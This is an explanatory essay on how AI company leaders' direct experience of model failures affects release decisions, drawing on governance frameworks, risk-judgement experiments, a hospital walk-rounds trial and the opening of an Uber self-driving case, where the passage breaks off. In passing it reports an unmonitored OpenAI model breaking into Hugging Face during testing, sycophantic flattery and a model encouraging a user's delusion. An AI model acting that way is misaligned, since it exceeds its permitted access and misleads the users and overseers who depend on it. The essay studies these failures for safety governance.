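# How leaders' direct experience with model failures shapes safety decisions

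## What direct experience of a failing model is, and who decides on release

A company that has trained a new language model has to decide whether to release it and on what terms, and later whether to restrict or withdraw it. A few people usually make these decisions, including the chief executive, a safety officer and sometimes the board. They learn about most of the model's failures from test scores and summaries prepared by others, but some have also used the model and seen it fail. It is an open question whether seeing failures firsthand makes their decisions more careful, less careful or no different.

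Two executives are deciding whether to release the same model. One reads that it gave a safe answer to 98% of the prompts in a safety test. The other has spent an evening playing a user who believes that strangers are sending coded messages. The model agreed, asked for details and, forty exchanges in, offered to help decode them. The first executive might well approve the release and the second hold it back, but it is hard to say which of them is better informed. If the test had 1,000 prompts, the first knows that 20 answers were unsafe but not what they said. The second has seen one failure in detail but doesn't know whether it would happen to one user in ten or one in ten million.

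No researcher has compared AI leaders who probe their models with leaders who don't. The evidence consists of experiments on judgment, a randomised trial with hospital executives, and incomplete records of what leaders at technology companies saw and then did in several episodes between 2017 and 2026. Any claim about how the experience itself affected an AI leader's decision is therefore an inference.

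### Four ways a failure can reach a leader

Leaders have direct experience of a model's behaviour when they use the model, probe it or read its unedited conversations themselves, but not when they only read a score or a summary.

The great advantage of probing a model in person is that a leader can follow up on an odd answer. By rephrasing, pushing harder or coming back the next day, the leader learns how little pressure the failure takes and how plausible the bad answer sounds. But a leader can test only a narrow range of cases. A chief executive does not naturally write like a frightened sixteen-year-old, and probably can't judge whether a recipe for a toxin would work. The model on the executive's laptop may also differ from the public one, for instance in its system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user's first message).

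Watching a tester at work makes up for some of this. Someone who has attacked models for a year will find failures in ten minutes that a newcomer would not find in a week. But the tester or the tester's manager chooses what to show, and a team that wants approval has a strong reason to choose what makes the model look good. The extreme case is a staged demonstration, a trial arranged for a leader so that the system's faults are less likely to appear. The leader may not be able to tell it from an honest trial, and will vividly remember the system working.

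Unedited transcripts have a different strength because they can show real users, including kinds of user no executive would think to imitate. They include both the model's words and whatever provoked them. But the reader can't ask the model a follow-up question, and somebody has chosen which transcripts to include. A folder of the worst conversations doesn't show how common they are, and a small random sample may contain nothing alarming.

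Only a score can cover thousands of cases and allow a comparison with last month's model. But it does this by counting a clumsy answer and one that encourages a delusion as one failure each, and it covers only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Many tests also use single prompts, so they miss a fault that builds up over forty exchanges. A written summary can restore some of the detail, but it also reflects its writer's view of what the reader needs to know.

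All of this assumes that someone was monitoring the model. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the model wasn't monitored because the company had underestimated what it could do. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. A company that underestimates a model may therefore fail to collect the evidence that would correct its estimate.

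### What practice teaches that a report leaves out

The idea that direct experience can teach something a good report cannot has a long history outside AI. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, based *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) on the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognize a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. Polanyi also cited an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them electric shocks after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shocks but could not say which syllables preceded them. They had tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words.

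The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar among physicists. In the early 1970s he studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, whose design was already in print. No laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had built a working laser, and contact with a go-between who had not built one was not enough. Even long contact with a successful builder sometimes failed, partly because the builders did not know which details mattered. For example, one electrical lead had to be short, and early builders could get this right without realising it was important.

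Collins's finding about go-betweens is the part most relevant to AI companies. A tester who has spent weeks with a model may sense that a new version is off before they can say what is wrong, as some of OpenAI's testers did in 2025. If a manager who has never used the model passes that impression on in a summary, whatever the tester couldn't put into words is lost. The analogy therefore supports the modest claim that a report can be honest, and complete as far as its writer knows, and still omit what mattered.

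Collins's laser research does not show that an executive should trust an evening's impressions of a model. A laser builder soon finds out whether the laser fires. An executive who approves a model on feel gets no such feedback, since the harm may come months later to people the executive never hears about, and practice without feedback can produce confidence as easily as skill. Collins's physicists also needed long contact with someone who had already succeeded, much more than a twenty-minute demonstration. And observers would struggle to distinguish an executive's trained sense that something is wrong from a dislike of the model's new tone. Using the model will not give a leader the testers' expertise, but it may at least help the leader understand their complaints.

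### How companies check a model before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks unusually plainly. OpenAI published it after an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

Much of the work consists of evaluations, repeatable tests that score a model on a set of tasks or prompts. Some cover mathematics, coding or conversation, and OpenAI treats these scores as a proxy for usefulness. Safety evaluations test, for example, whether a model helps malicious users and how it answers questions about suicide. At the time, the evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harms by a malicious user, while those for deception and hallucination (confidently making things up) were used more to track progress.

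The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out a separate procedure for the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Every covered model goes through automated evaluations, each with a score fixed in advance that indicates the model may be near a dangerous threshold. Staff run these evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, and treat the results as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use. "Deep dives" can follow, in which human experts attack the model or outside laboratories run their own studies. The company's safety advisers may call for a deep dive when they want more evidence, but they may also recommend no further action if the model stays below those scores, so the rules don't guarantee that people will examine it closely.

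Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticizes AI companies for narrowing the practice to attacks on a finished model. It argues that red teaming should begin when someone first proposes the product, by asking whether the plan makes sense, and that managers, lawyers and risk staff can take part. It also warns that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" if nobody tracks the findings, fixes the faults and checks the fixes. This is a reasonable argument for including leaders, but it is based on experience in the military and in cybersecurity, and the paper does not measure how leaders' attendance affects decisions.

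The hands-on check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", is less formal than the methods above. Experienced staff talk to a new model at length and judge how it behaves, to catch what the automated tests miss. OpenAI concedes that this involves "an element of judgment and taste". The last method is the A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different users and compares their ratings and use. This brings in ordinary people, but the results are aggregated, and a user may well give a thumbs-up to flattery that is leading them into a bad decision.

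Sustained human contact with the model happens mainly in red teaming and the vibe checks, which testers carry out, while the decision maker typically gets a document.

### Who decides

At Anthropic the document is called a Risk Report. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, internal experts assess the evidence on what the models can do, how they behave and how well the safeguards work, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The report and their criticisms then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. Together, these two make the final decision on the assessment and any resulting deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help govern the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. However,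 they must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request an outside review, according to the policy's record of changes.

These reports appear every three to six months rather than with each new model, but a significantly more capable model needs its own analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer is also responsible for approving individual deployment decisions where the policy applies.

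OpenAI concentrates the authority further. A Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to go ahead and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group, and leadership also appoints the group's members. The board can reverse the decision. For some earlier releases, OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the same rules.

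The current rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* may not last. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that a coming model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. It had already moved one kind of decision to people lower in the hierarchy. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within thirty minutes that the alarm is false. That rule covers models in training and testing, not release, but it lets the people examining what a model has just done stop it.

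Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels cannot be generally released until a corporate governance body finds the written case for its safety adequate. The framework does not name an individual to make this decision.

None of these rules requires the person who approves a release to use the model first. A chief executive may choose to spend every evening with a new model, but could also follow every rule having read only the reports.

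This matters more because the scores increasingly don't settle the question, and when an assessment is subjective, it makes a difference who has handled the model. OpenAI's rules call for "holistic judgment" on whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

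The procedures also deal with catastrophic risks from weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI itself. They mostly don't cover a model that encourages one person's delusion. For such behaviour, OpenAI promised in May 2025 to explicitly approve the model's conduct at every launch, and to block a launch if testers' impressions were bad, even when A/B test results were good. It did not say who would give the approval. The published rules contain little guidance on what the executive who spent an evening with the coded messages should do next.

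### Three rival expectations

One hypothesis is that seeing a model fail makes leaders more cautious, because they give more weight to a failure they have watched than to a failure rate. If so, leaders who have seen a failure should be quicker to delay or restrict a model than colleagues who saw only the numbers, and their restrictions should target the kind of failure they saw. For example, a leader shaken by a delusional conversation would tighten the rules on delusions but might not address an equally serious security problem.

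Direct experience could just as plausibly lead leaders to dismiss warnings. Most sessions with a modern model go well, and a leader who has used one daily for a month without trouble may feel justified in discounting a tester's report of a rare failure. Finding and fixing a fault could have the same effect if the leader assumes that fixing one example fixed the model. If this happens, the record should show leaders citing their own good experience while overruling people who have tested more widely.

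Alternatively, experience may matter little compared with incentives and authority. A rival may be about to launch, revenue may depend on the release date, and the people who have seen the worst failures may have no power to stop the release. If so, a leader with the same experience would decide differently once the competition changed, and managers facing a deadline would overrule testers who had vivid evidence of failures.

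These are hard to tell apart using case histories. Leaders who are enthusiastic about a product tend both to use it more and to want it released, so heavy use and quick approval can occur together without one causing the other. The public record is also skewed, because journalists and companies write up launches that went wrong, while an executive who tries a model, dislikes it and quietly holds it back may never be written about.

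## How people judge rare risks from their own experience

Experiments avoid one difficulty with case histories because the researcher, rather than the participant's enthusiasm, determines how each participant learns about a risk. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) introduces the question with the example of a childhood vaccine. Parents who look it up read that up to 1 child in 1,000 will develop a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 will have seizures. Their doctor knows the same figures, but has also vaccinated many children and seldom seen either reaction. The doctor may therefore worry less than the parents.

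### Odds on paper and odds met in practice

To test this, Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two gambles. Half of the students read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each click showed one random outcome from that button's gamble. Students could click for free as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

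One of the six problems resembles a release decision, in which delay brings a fairly predictable loss and going ahead carries a small chance of a much larger one. Students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average (0.1 × 32 = 3.2). Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had clicked. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if the clickers gave rare events too little weight.

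The main reason seems to be that the students stopped clicking early. The median student clicked 15 times, or about seven times per button, and in samples that small a rare event usually turns up less often than its probability implies, as it did for 78% of the students who clicked. This affected their choices. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than the odds implied gambled, compared with only 6 of the 13 who saw it at least that often. Recent clicks also counted for more. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. If executives are similar, a failure in the first week of testing may carry less weight than later results when they decide whether to launch.

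Researchers dispute whether any of this is a quirk of psychology. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, objected that a student who never saw the 32-point loss can't have given it too little weight, because that student didn't know it was possible. They reanalysed the original data using prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, which holds that people give small probabilities more weight than they deserve. The theory fitted only 27% of the clickers' choices when judged by the true odds, but 69% when judged by the outcomes each student had seen, slightly more than the 63% among students who read the odds. When Fox and Hadar repeated the experiment with 46 students, the participants recalled quite accurately how often each outcome had appeared. On this view, people reason about experience much as they reason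 about written odds, but their experience is a poor sample.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how it was measured, much smaller than the original 36. It was about 20 points when one option was certain, and much smaller when both were risky. Sampling error was the largest cause of the gap. In 36% of the trials where people could stop sampling when they liked, they stopped before seeing every possible outcome.

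But sampling error may not fully explain the gap. Several experimenters reduced or removed it, for instance by making everyone take 100 draws, and Wulff and colleagues calculated an average remaining gap of 14.8 points in those studies. Individual results ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points, and some methods had side effects that make their results hard to interpret. In *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues found the opposite pattern after controlling for biased samples.

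If Fox and Hadar are right, a company would only need to show leaders a larger and more representative set of conversations. If part of the gap remains even with good sampling, leaders could see such a set and still treat the rare failure too lightly, so they would also need to see its rate in writing. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, call description and experience "powerful but imperfect teachers of risk", which is some reason to use both.

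None of these percentages should be applied to AI companies. The students were playing for 2 cents a point. Olschewski and colleagues (2023) point out in *The future of decisions from experience* that most of this research uses a simplified task with numbers as feedback, whereas a model's failure is a conversation that may be upsetting to read. Wulff and colleagues also included only experiments in which people began with no information about the odds, while an executive usually has a test score as well as experience. The loss from a delay is also uncertain, because nobody knows what a rival will do in the meantime. A release decision may therefore be closer to the choices between two risky options, where the gap was small. It is safer to assume that the sampling problem applies to AI companies, because it follows from arithmetic.

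### What a hundred conversations can show

Suppose a model fails in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and a leader tries 100 conversations picked at random from the kind its users have. The leader's chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The leader would need to try about 2,995 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A million conversations with the public would produce about 1,000 failures.

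The chance of seeing at least one failure depends on the number of tries and the true failure rate:

| Random conversations tried | Fails 1 in 100 | Fails 1 in 1,000 | Fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

The same arithmetic applies to automated evaluations. A test with 1,000 random prompts would miss a one-in-a-thousand failure more than a third of the time, though a computer can easily run another 10,000 prompts.

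A run of 100 conversations without a failure rules out very little, because even a model that fails 3% of the time would have about one such run in twenty. A leader who sees one failure in 20 tries might estimate a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%, since the leader may have been unlucky to see any failure or lucky to see only one. For a product with a million conversations, that range is roughly 1,000 to 250,000 failures.

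If ten executives each try 100 random conversations with the model that fails once in 1,000, on average nine will see no failures. The tenth will see one failure in 100, ten times the true rate. If all ten trust their own experience, nine will think the testers are exaggerating and one will think the testers are hiding something. So the same amount of direct experience can make one leader more cautious and another more dismissive, purely by chance. Pooling their results would help, since together they have tried 1,000 conversations, but the nine would have to give the tenth's report as much weight as what they saw themselves.

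All of these figures assume random conversations, and hardly anyone probes a model that way. A tester who plays a user with delusions about coded messages has picked the role because it is likely to cause trouble. Say the model encourages the delusion in 6 of 20 such conversations. The tester has proved that the failure exists, and has a rough rate of 30% for this kind of conversation. How often the public will meet it also depends on how many users talk to the model like this:

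failures per conversation = share of conversations of this kind × failure rate within that kind

A million conversations will contain about 30 such failures if 1 conversation in 10,000 is of this kind, and about 3,000 if 1 in 100 is. Even a skilled tester can't find out which rate is right by probing the model more, because the rate depends on how people use it. The company has to get the rate from records of real use, or guess.

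The rarity of a failure is less reassuring when misuse is deliberate. Someone who wants a recipe for a toxin will rephrase and retry until something works, much as a red teamer does. The risk then depends heavily on whether a working method exists and how much effort it takes to find, and the failure rate among ordinary users is nearly irrelevant.

An executive's casual probing is weak evidence of a model's safety. The chats aren't a random sample, and 100 of them about the executive's own work may be worth far fewer than 100 independent tries. The executive also isn't skilled enough at looking for faults for finding none to mean much. But if the executive does find a serious fault within an hour, that is useful to know because it shows that an amateur can find one.

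### Near misses and uneventful use

Many real events fall between success and failure. Some are near misses, which could have caused serious harm but, by luck, did not. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people tend to draw the wrong lesson from near misses, even though these could in principle teach them about a risk without the damage. Students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and only failure lowered the ratings significantly.

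In a second set of studies, participants who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than those who did not. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily concluded that failure was less likely. A leader might likewise quote a model's failure rate correctly and still worry less about it after a near miss.

In at least one of the experiments, the groups differed only in whether the screen showed an extra paragraph of near-miss information. Participants read about the lucky escapes rather than living through them, so this is not evidence about direct experience in particular. A reassuring summary could presumably have the same effect on an executive as reassuring first-hand experience.

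The finding also may not hold when people have money at stake and can see the odds. In *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019), 160 people priced insurance against a loss on a roulette wheel. One field in 18 cost the player money, and the two next to it counted as near misses. People who priced the insurance individually did not significantly change their valuations after a near miss. In a market with other players, buyers became slightly more careful after a near miss, bidding about 0.26 units more for insurance when the average bid was 2.2.

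Part of the explanation may be how people interpret the event. Heinrich and colleagues cite *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), which distinguishes two ways of seeing a near miss. People who see a disaster that almost happened can judge the system vulnerable and take fewer risks, while people who see a disaster that could have happened but didn't can judge the same system resilient and take more. Suppose a tester catches a dangerous fault the day before a launch. A leader could take this as proof that the checks work, or as proof that the company avoided a disaster only because one person was curious. Watching the model misbehave might push a leader towards the second interpretation, but none of these experiments tested that.

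Repetition can also make people less cautious, even without a near miss. *The psychology of escalating risk* describes an experiment in which 160 people walked along a virtual plank that seemed to hang in mid-air. Given repeated opportunities, they took bigger risks while their emotional reactions faded, and the people whose reactions faded most increased their risks fastest. Walking a virtual plank is very different from using software, but executives who gradually relax the precautions around their own AI agents may be following a similar pattern.

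### Losing confidence after seeing a machine err

Research on forecasting suggests the opposite. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether a statistical algorithm or a human forecaster would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after seeing them make the same mistake.

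Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgment, so the reaction to a visible error isn't a general dislike of machines. Their review of earlier work treats that reaction as a separate finding. The two results are compatible if people start out trusting an algorithm, perhaps too much, and then overreact when it makes a mistake.

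Executives who see a model fail may become cautious without making better decisions. The participants in the forecasting experiments switched to a worse forecaster. An AI company would make the same mistake if it held back a new model after one shocking conversation and left in public use an older model that fails more often but has never failed in front of the chief executive. To avoid this, someone has to try the same prompts on both models.

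Executives' situation differs from that of the participants in these experiments. A participant who stopped using the algorithm lost a little money, but an executive who drops a model may have to give up a launch, and so has a strong motive to overlook its failures. Executives have also often spent years building what they are judging. A statistical forecast can only be wrong by some amount, whereas a chatbot can apologise and give a better answer on the second try, which may restore more confidence than it should.

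### When a practised judgment deserves trust

Some people develop reliable instincts from experience. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied skilled intuition in people such as firefighters. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed when they compared their views. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that an intuition is worth trusting if the environment is predictable enough to have patterns and the person has had a real opportunity to learn them, which takes practice and prompt, clear feedback. How confident the person feels is a poor guide to whether the intuition is reliable.

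An experienced tester partly meets these conditions. Testers get plenty of practice, because they can try hundreds of prompts in a week, and they get feedback within seconds, when the model either gives the dangerous answer or refuses. The environment is also regular, at least within one model and to some extent across a model family, though a new training method can make old instincts misleading. So a tester's sense that a model will fail under a certain kind of pressure, or that this version behaves differently from the last, deserves considerable weight even before the tester can explain it. The tester's estimate of how many users will be harmed deserves much less, because testers seldom learn what happened to users after the launch.

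The chief executive does worse on every condition. Even a busy company makes few major releases a year, and each involves a different model, different competitors and different safeguards. Feedback on safety is slow and ambiguous. If nothing terrible happens after a risky launch, the decision may have been sound or the company may have been lucky, and Dillon and Tinsley's participants barely distinguished between the two. If the executive delays a model, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had launched on schedule.

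Chief executives do, however, get fast and plentiful feedback on whether people like the product. They see usage figures daily, and someone who has launched a dozen products may be excellent at judging what will be popular. An executive who spends an evening with a new model may come away feeling that it is ready, without being able to tell whether that feeling comes from their sense of what will be popular or from any sense they have of the model's dangers.

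## Hospital executives on the wards: a randomised trial

The closest thing to a randomised test of leaders' direct experience is a hospital trial described by Tucker and Singer (2013) in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*. Senior managers watched frontline staff at work and asked them what was unsafe. Afterwards, nurses in the participating areas were slightly less convinced that safety and quality were improving than nurses in comparable areas elsewhere. The researchers had expected the visits to improve safety.

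Management by walking around began at Hewlett-Packard, and Toyota has a similar practice in which managers go to where the work happens. In theory, managers who see a problem in context understand its causes better than those who read about it, and are keener to fix it. Their presence should also show staff that the organisation takes problems seriously. The theory about seeing problems first-hand is close to the hypothesis that direct experience makes AI leaders more cautious.

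### What the executives did

The programme ran in cycles of about three months, each in a single work area such as an emergency department or intensive care unit. Four senior managers, for example the chief executive and the heads of nursing, medicine and operations, each spent between 30 minutes and two hours there. They watched different work, so one might follow a nurse giving out medication while another followed a physician. The managers also held a "safety forum", an informal meeting where a larger group of staff discussed the area's strengths and weaknesses.

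At a debrief, the executives, the area's manager, some frontline staff and the hospital's patient safety officer went through the problems and decided what, if anything, to do about each. The hospital then made the fixes, and the researchers encouraged managers to tell staff what had changed. The executives then moved on to another area. Over 18 months a typical hospital completed one cycle in each of four areas, so no executive got to know any area very well.

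Tucker and Singer selected 92 American hospitals at random and randomly assigned 24 of them to the programme, which started in January 2005. This improved on earlier research, most of which covered hospitals that had volunteered. In one earlier study, seven hospitals started similar visits, but only two kept them up for three years. Those two reported better attitudes to safety, but nobody reported what happened at the other five.

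Twenty of the 24 hospitals completed the programme (19 according to the paper's abstract). Of the other four, one went out of business, one changed owners and two had heavy turnover among senior managers. Forty-eight of the 68 control hospitals completed the follow-up survey. The main analysis compared 56 work areas in the programme with 138 control areas. Hospitals in the programme reported 1,245 safety problems.

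### A small fall in nurses' ratings

Before and after the programme, nurses used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with four statements, including that patient safety at the hospital was improving and that they were getting fewer complaints. The average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the programme's areas and stayed at 3.8 in the control areas.

The fall of 0.09 was not statistically significant on its own. After adjusting for differences such as hospital size, type of work area and a low starting score, Tucker and Singer estimated that the programme lowered ratings by 0.17 points relative to the controls (95% confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.33, p < 0.05). The trial is good evidence that the visits brought no large benefit, at least as judged by nurses, but only modest evidence that they did harm.

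The meaning of the lower ratings is also unclear. Tucker and Singer suspect that the visits raised hopes of change and then disappointed them. But spending an hour listing hazards might also lower a nurse's opinion of a ward that is no more dangerous than before. A safety officer at one hospital described both effects, saying that the visits made people more aware of problems and that when nothing was resolved, "it becomes a bone of contention".

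Injury figures might have resolved the question, but the hospitals refused to share their incident data. The researchers also tested clinical measures that hospitals began to publish after the study started, such as death and readmission rates, and found no significant relationship. Four programme hospitals and 20 controls left the study, which also adds some uncertainty, although their starting ratings were similar to those of the hospitals that stayed.

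### Where the visits helped and where they backfired

In one of the most improved areas, a surgical and medical ward, the medication room was too small for two nurses to prepare drugs at the same time. The chief operating officer called it a little thing, but had thought while watching the nurses work, "Wait a minute, that is difficult for them." Managers and staff agreed to move the room to a larger space. In an emergency department that also improved, a nurse almost gave a patient the wrong drug because two similar ones sat side by side in the dispensing cabinet. The nurse told the chief nursing officer, and a pharmacist came right away and rearranged the drawer.

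The opposite happened in other areas. One emergency department's manager spent the whole safety forum getting staff to rank their problems, and the department solved none of them. Its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. At another hospital, managers filled much of the list with staff lapses, such as unwashed hands and an unlocked cabinet, and nine of the recorded solutions were to "educate staff". This probably explains why nurses there didn't feel helped.

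These stories come from the areas with the largest rises and falls, and they probably exaggerate the effect of good and bad follow-up. On average only about five or six nurses per area answered each survey, so a large swing can simply result from who replied.

The statistical evidence supports the same conclusion, though it has its own weaknesses. In 24 areas, staff scored each problem for severity, likelihood and ease of solution. Ratings improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy, meaning staff could fix them within 30 days. Across all the programme's areas, ratings also improved more where a senior manager was responsible for a larger share of the fixes.

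The accepted manuscript overstates both effects. It equates a 27-percentage-point rise in the share of easy fixes with a full point on the five-point scale, but the coefficient of 1.00 is for a rise from 0% to 100%, so 27 points correspond to 0.27. Similarly, a 23-point rise in the share of problems assigned to senior managers corresponds to about 0.18, not the 0.79 in the text. The corrected effects are still at least as large as the programme's average harm.

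Neither pattern shows that follow-up caused the improvement, because nobody randomised how areas handled their problems. A well-run ward may both fix small problems quickly and have contented nurses. The 24 areas that scored their problems also belonged to only eight hospitals. Solving the most serious and frequent problems was not significantly related to ratings, but these areas solved 88% of such problems on average. That left little variation to study, so the result is not evidence that serious problems can wait.

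More observation did not seem to help. Among the areas in the programme, each additional visit was associated with a rating about 0.04 points lower, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This may be because hospitals sent more visitors to areas that were already in trouble. Still, if watching the work were valuable in itself, the most visited areas should have done better than they did.

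### Other studies of executive rounds

An earlier trial had found no overall effect. Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, randomly assigned 23 units of a Houston hospital to receive executive visits or carry on as usual. One of six executives visited each chosen unit about once a month for three months and asked staff about near misses and what might harm the next patient. Afterwards, nurses in the visited units scored 78.3 out of 100 on a survey of attitudes to safety, compared with 77.9 in the other units.

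The 85 nurses in visited units who remembered taking part scored an average of 81.0, compared with 74.9 for the 198 nurses in control units who had not taken part. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the visits helped those who attended. But nobody assigned individual nurses to attend, and the visits took place only during the day, so the comparison is partly between day staff and night staff. The published averages also imply that the remaining control nurses scored roughly 82, higher than the nurses who attended in visited units. Some of these control nurses had attended a visit while working elsewhere and others weren't sure whether they had, so the visits may still have helped, but the high score suggests that the groups differed in other ways.

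The Houston result also suggests that follow-up may not be all that matters. Before it repeated the survey, the hospital had addressed eight of the twelve themes that staff raised, but the visited units as a whole still did no better. The fixes may have been too minor to notice, and some also reached the control units.

Later research has focused on whether staff hear what resulted from the visits. In *Providing Feedback Following Leadership Walkrounds is Associated with Better Patient Safety Culture*, Sexton, Adair and colleagues (2017) surveyed 16,797 staff at 31 Michigan hospitals. Safety culture scores were 15–27% higher, and reported burnout was lower, in the quarter of work settings where staff most often reported feedback after rounds than in the quarter where they reported it least often.

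This was a survey at a single point in time, and Sexton and colleagues acknowledge that executives may prefer to visit units where they feel comfortable. Four of the researchers worked for the company that runs the survey. More than a quarter of respondents weren't sure whether they had experienced rounds or feedback.

A recent Saudi study has similar limits. *Changes in Patient Safety Culture Alongside Leadership WalkRounds in Shaqra General Hospital* (Almohanna and Alharbi, 2026) reports that favourable answers to a staff survey rose from 69% in 2023 to 78.5% in 2025. But the hospital began formal rounds only in January 2025. Between the surveys it also went through accreditation and started another safety initiative, and the share of staff who responded nearly doubled. The researchers don't claim to have isolated the effect of the rounds.

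There is very little evidence on how leaders' visits to wards affect patients' health. Foster and Mazur (2023), in *Impact of leadership walkarounds on operational, cultural and clinical outcomes*, reviewed twelve studies and found only one that examined a clinical outcome. In that study, urinary infections from catheters fell after the visits began.

### What carries over to AI companies

The hospital trial counts against the simplest case for direct experience, that safety improves when leaders see the problems for themselves. The executives saw the problems and had considerable authority, yet the average nurse saw no improvement. But Tucker and Singer did not measure what the executives learned or whether it changed their decisions. The executives may have become much more worried about safety and then run out of time or money to act.

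That gap between worry and action could be smaller for a release decision. A chief executive who is alarmed by a model can delay it with a single instruction, whereas an alarmed hospital executive still needs someone to find a larger medication room. Direct experience might therefore influence a launch more than it influenced conditions on the wards. Repairing the model, however, is more like improving a ward because it takes staff, computing time and another round of tests.

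The finding about raised hopes probably transfers best. If an executive spends an afternoon with a red team, watches the model encourage a delusion and still launches on schedule, the testers can no longer believe that their warnings got lost in a summary, and they may put less effort into reporting the next failure. Testers might be more resilient than nurses, because finding faults is their job and they don't expect every fault to stop a launch. Even so, it would take a company little effort to make a senior person responsible for each serious finding and to tell the testers what was decided, especially when the decision was to do nothing.

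The success of easy fixes is much less likely to transfer to AI. Tucker and Singer suggest that hospitals have many small problems and few dominant ones, and that software companies may be similar. This could be true of a chatbot's clumsy or irritating answers, but not of help with a biological weapon, where one unsolved problem could matter more than a thousand solved ones. Easy fixes to a model can also be less durable than a hospital fix such as moving a medication room. A model that has learned to refuse one dangerous request may comply when a user rewords it.

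Hospital executives also had an advantage over leaders who watch a staged demonstration of a model. Ward managers knew when the visits were coming, but they could hardly hide a cramped room or a leaking roof for two hours. A presenter can hide a model's failures by avoiding the prompts that cause them.

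## Uber's self-driving unit prepares a ride for its chief executive, 2017–2018

Besides choosing easy cases, a team can stage a demonstration by altering the system beforehand, so that the leader tries something different from what the staff have been testing. Some employees of Uber's self-driving unit believe this happened in the months before one of its cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

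### A ride that had to go well

Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in the summer of 2017 and considered closing the self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, before deciding the company needed it. Boing Boing (2018) quotes a New York Times report that the team in Arizona saw a visit from Khosrowshahi as a critical chance to show progress and wanted to give him a ride without human intervention. The ride was due around April 2018, but according to Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, the cars were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver, the employee who sits at the wheel ready to take over.

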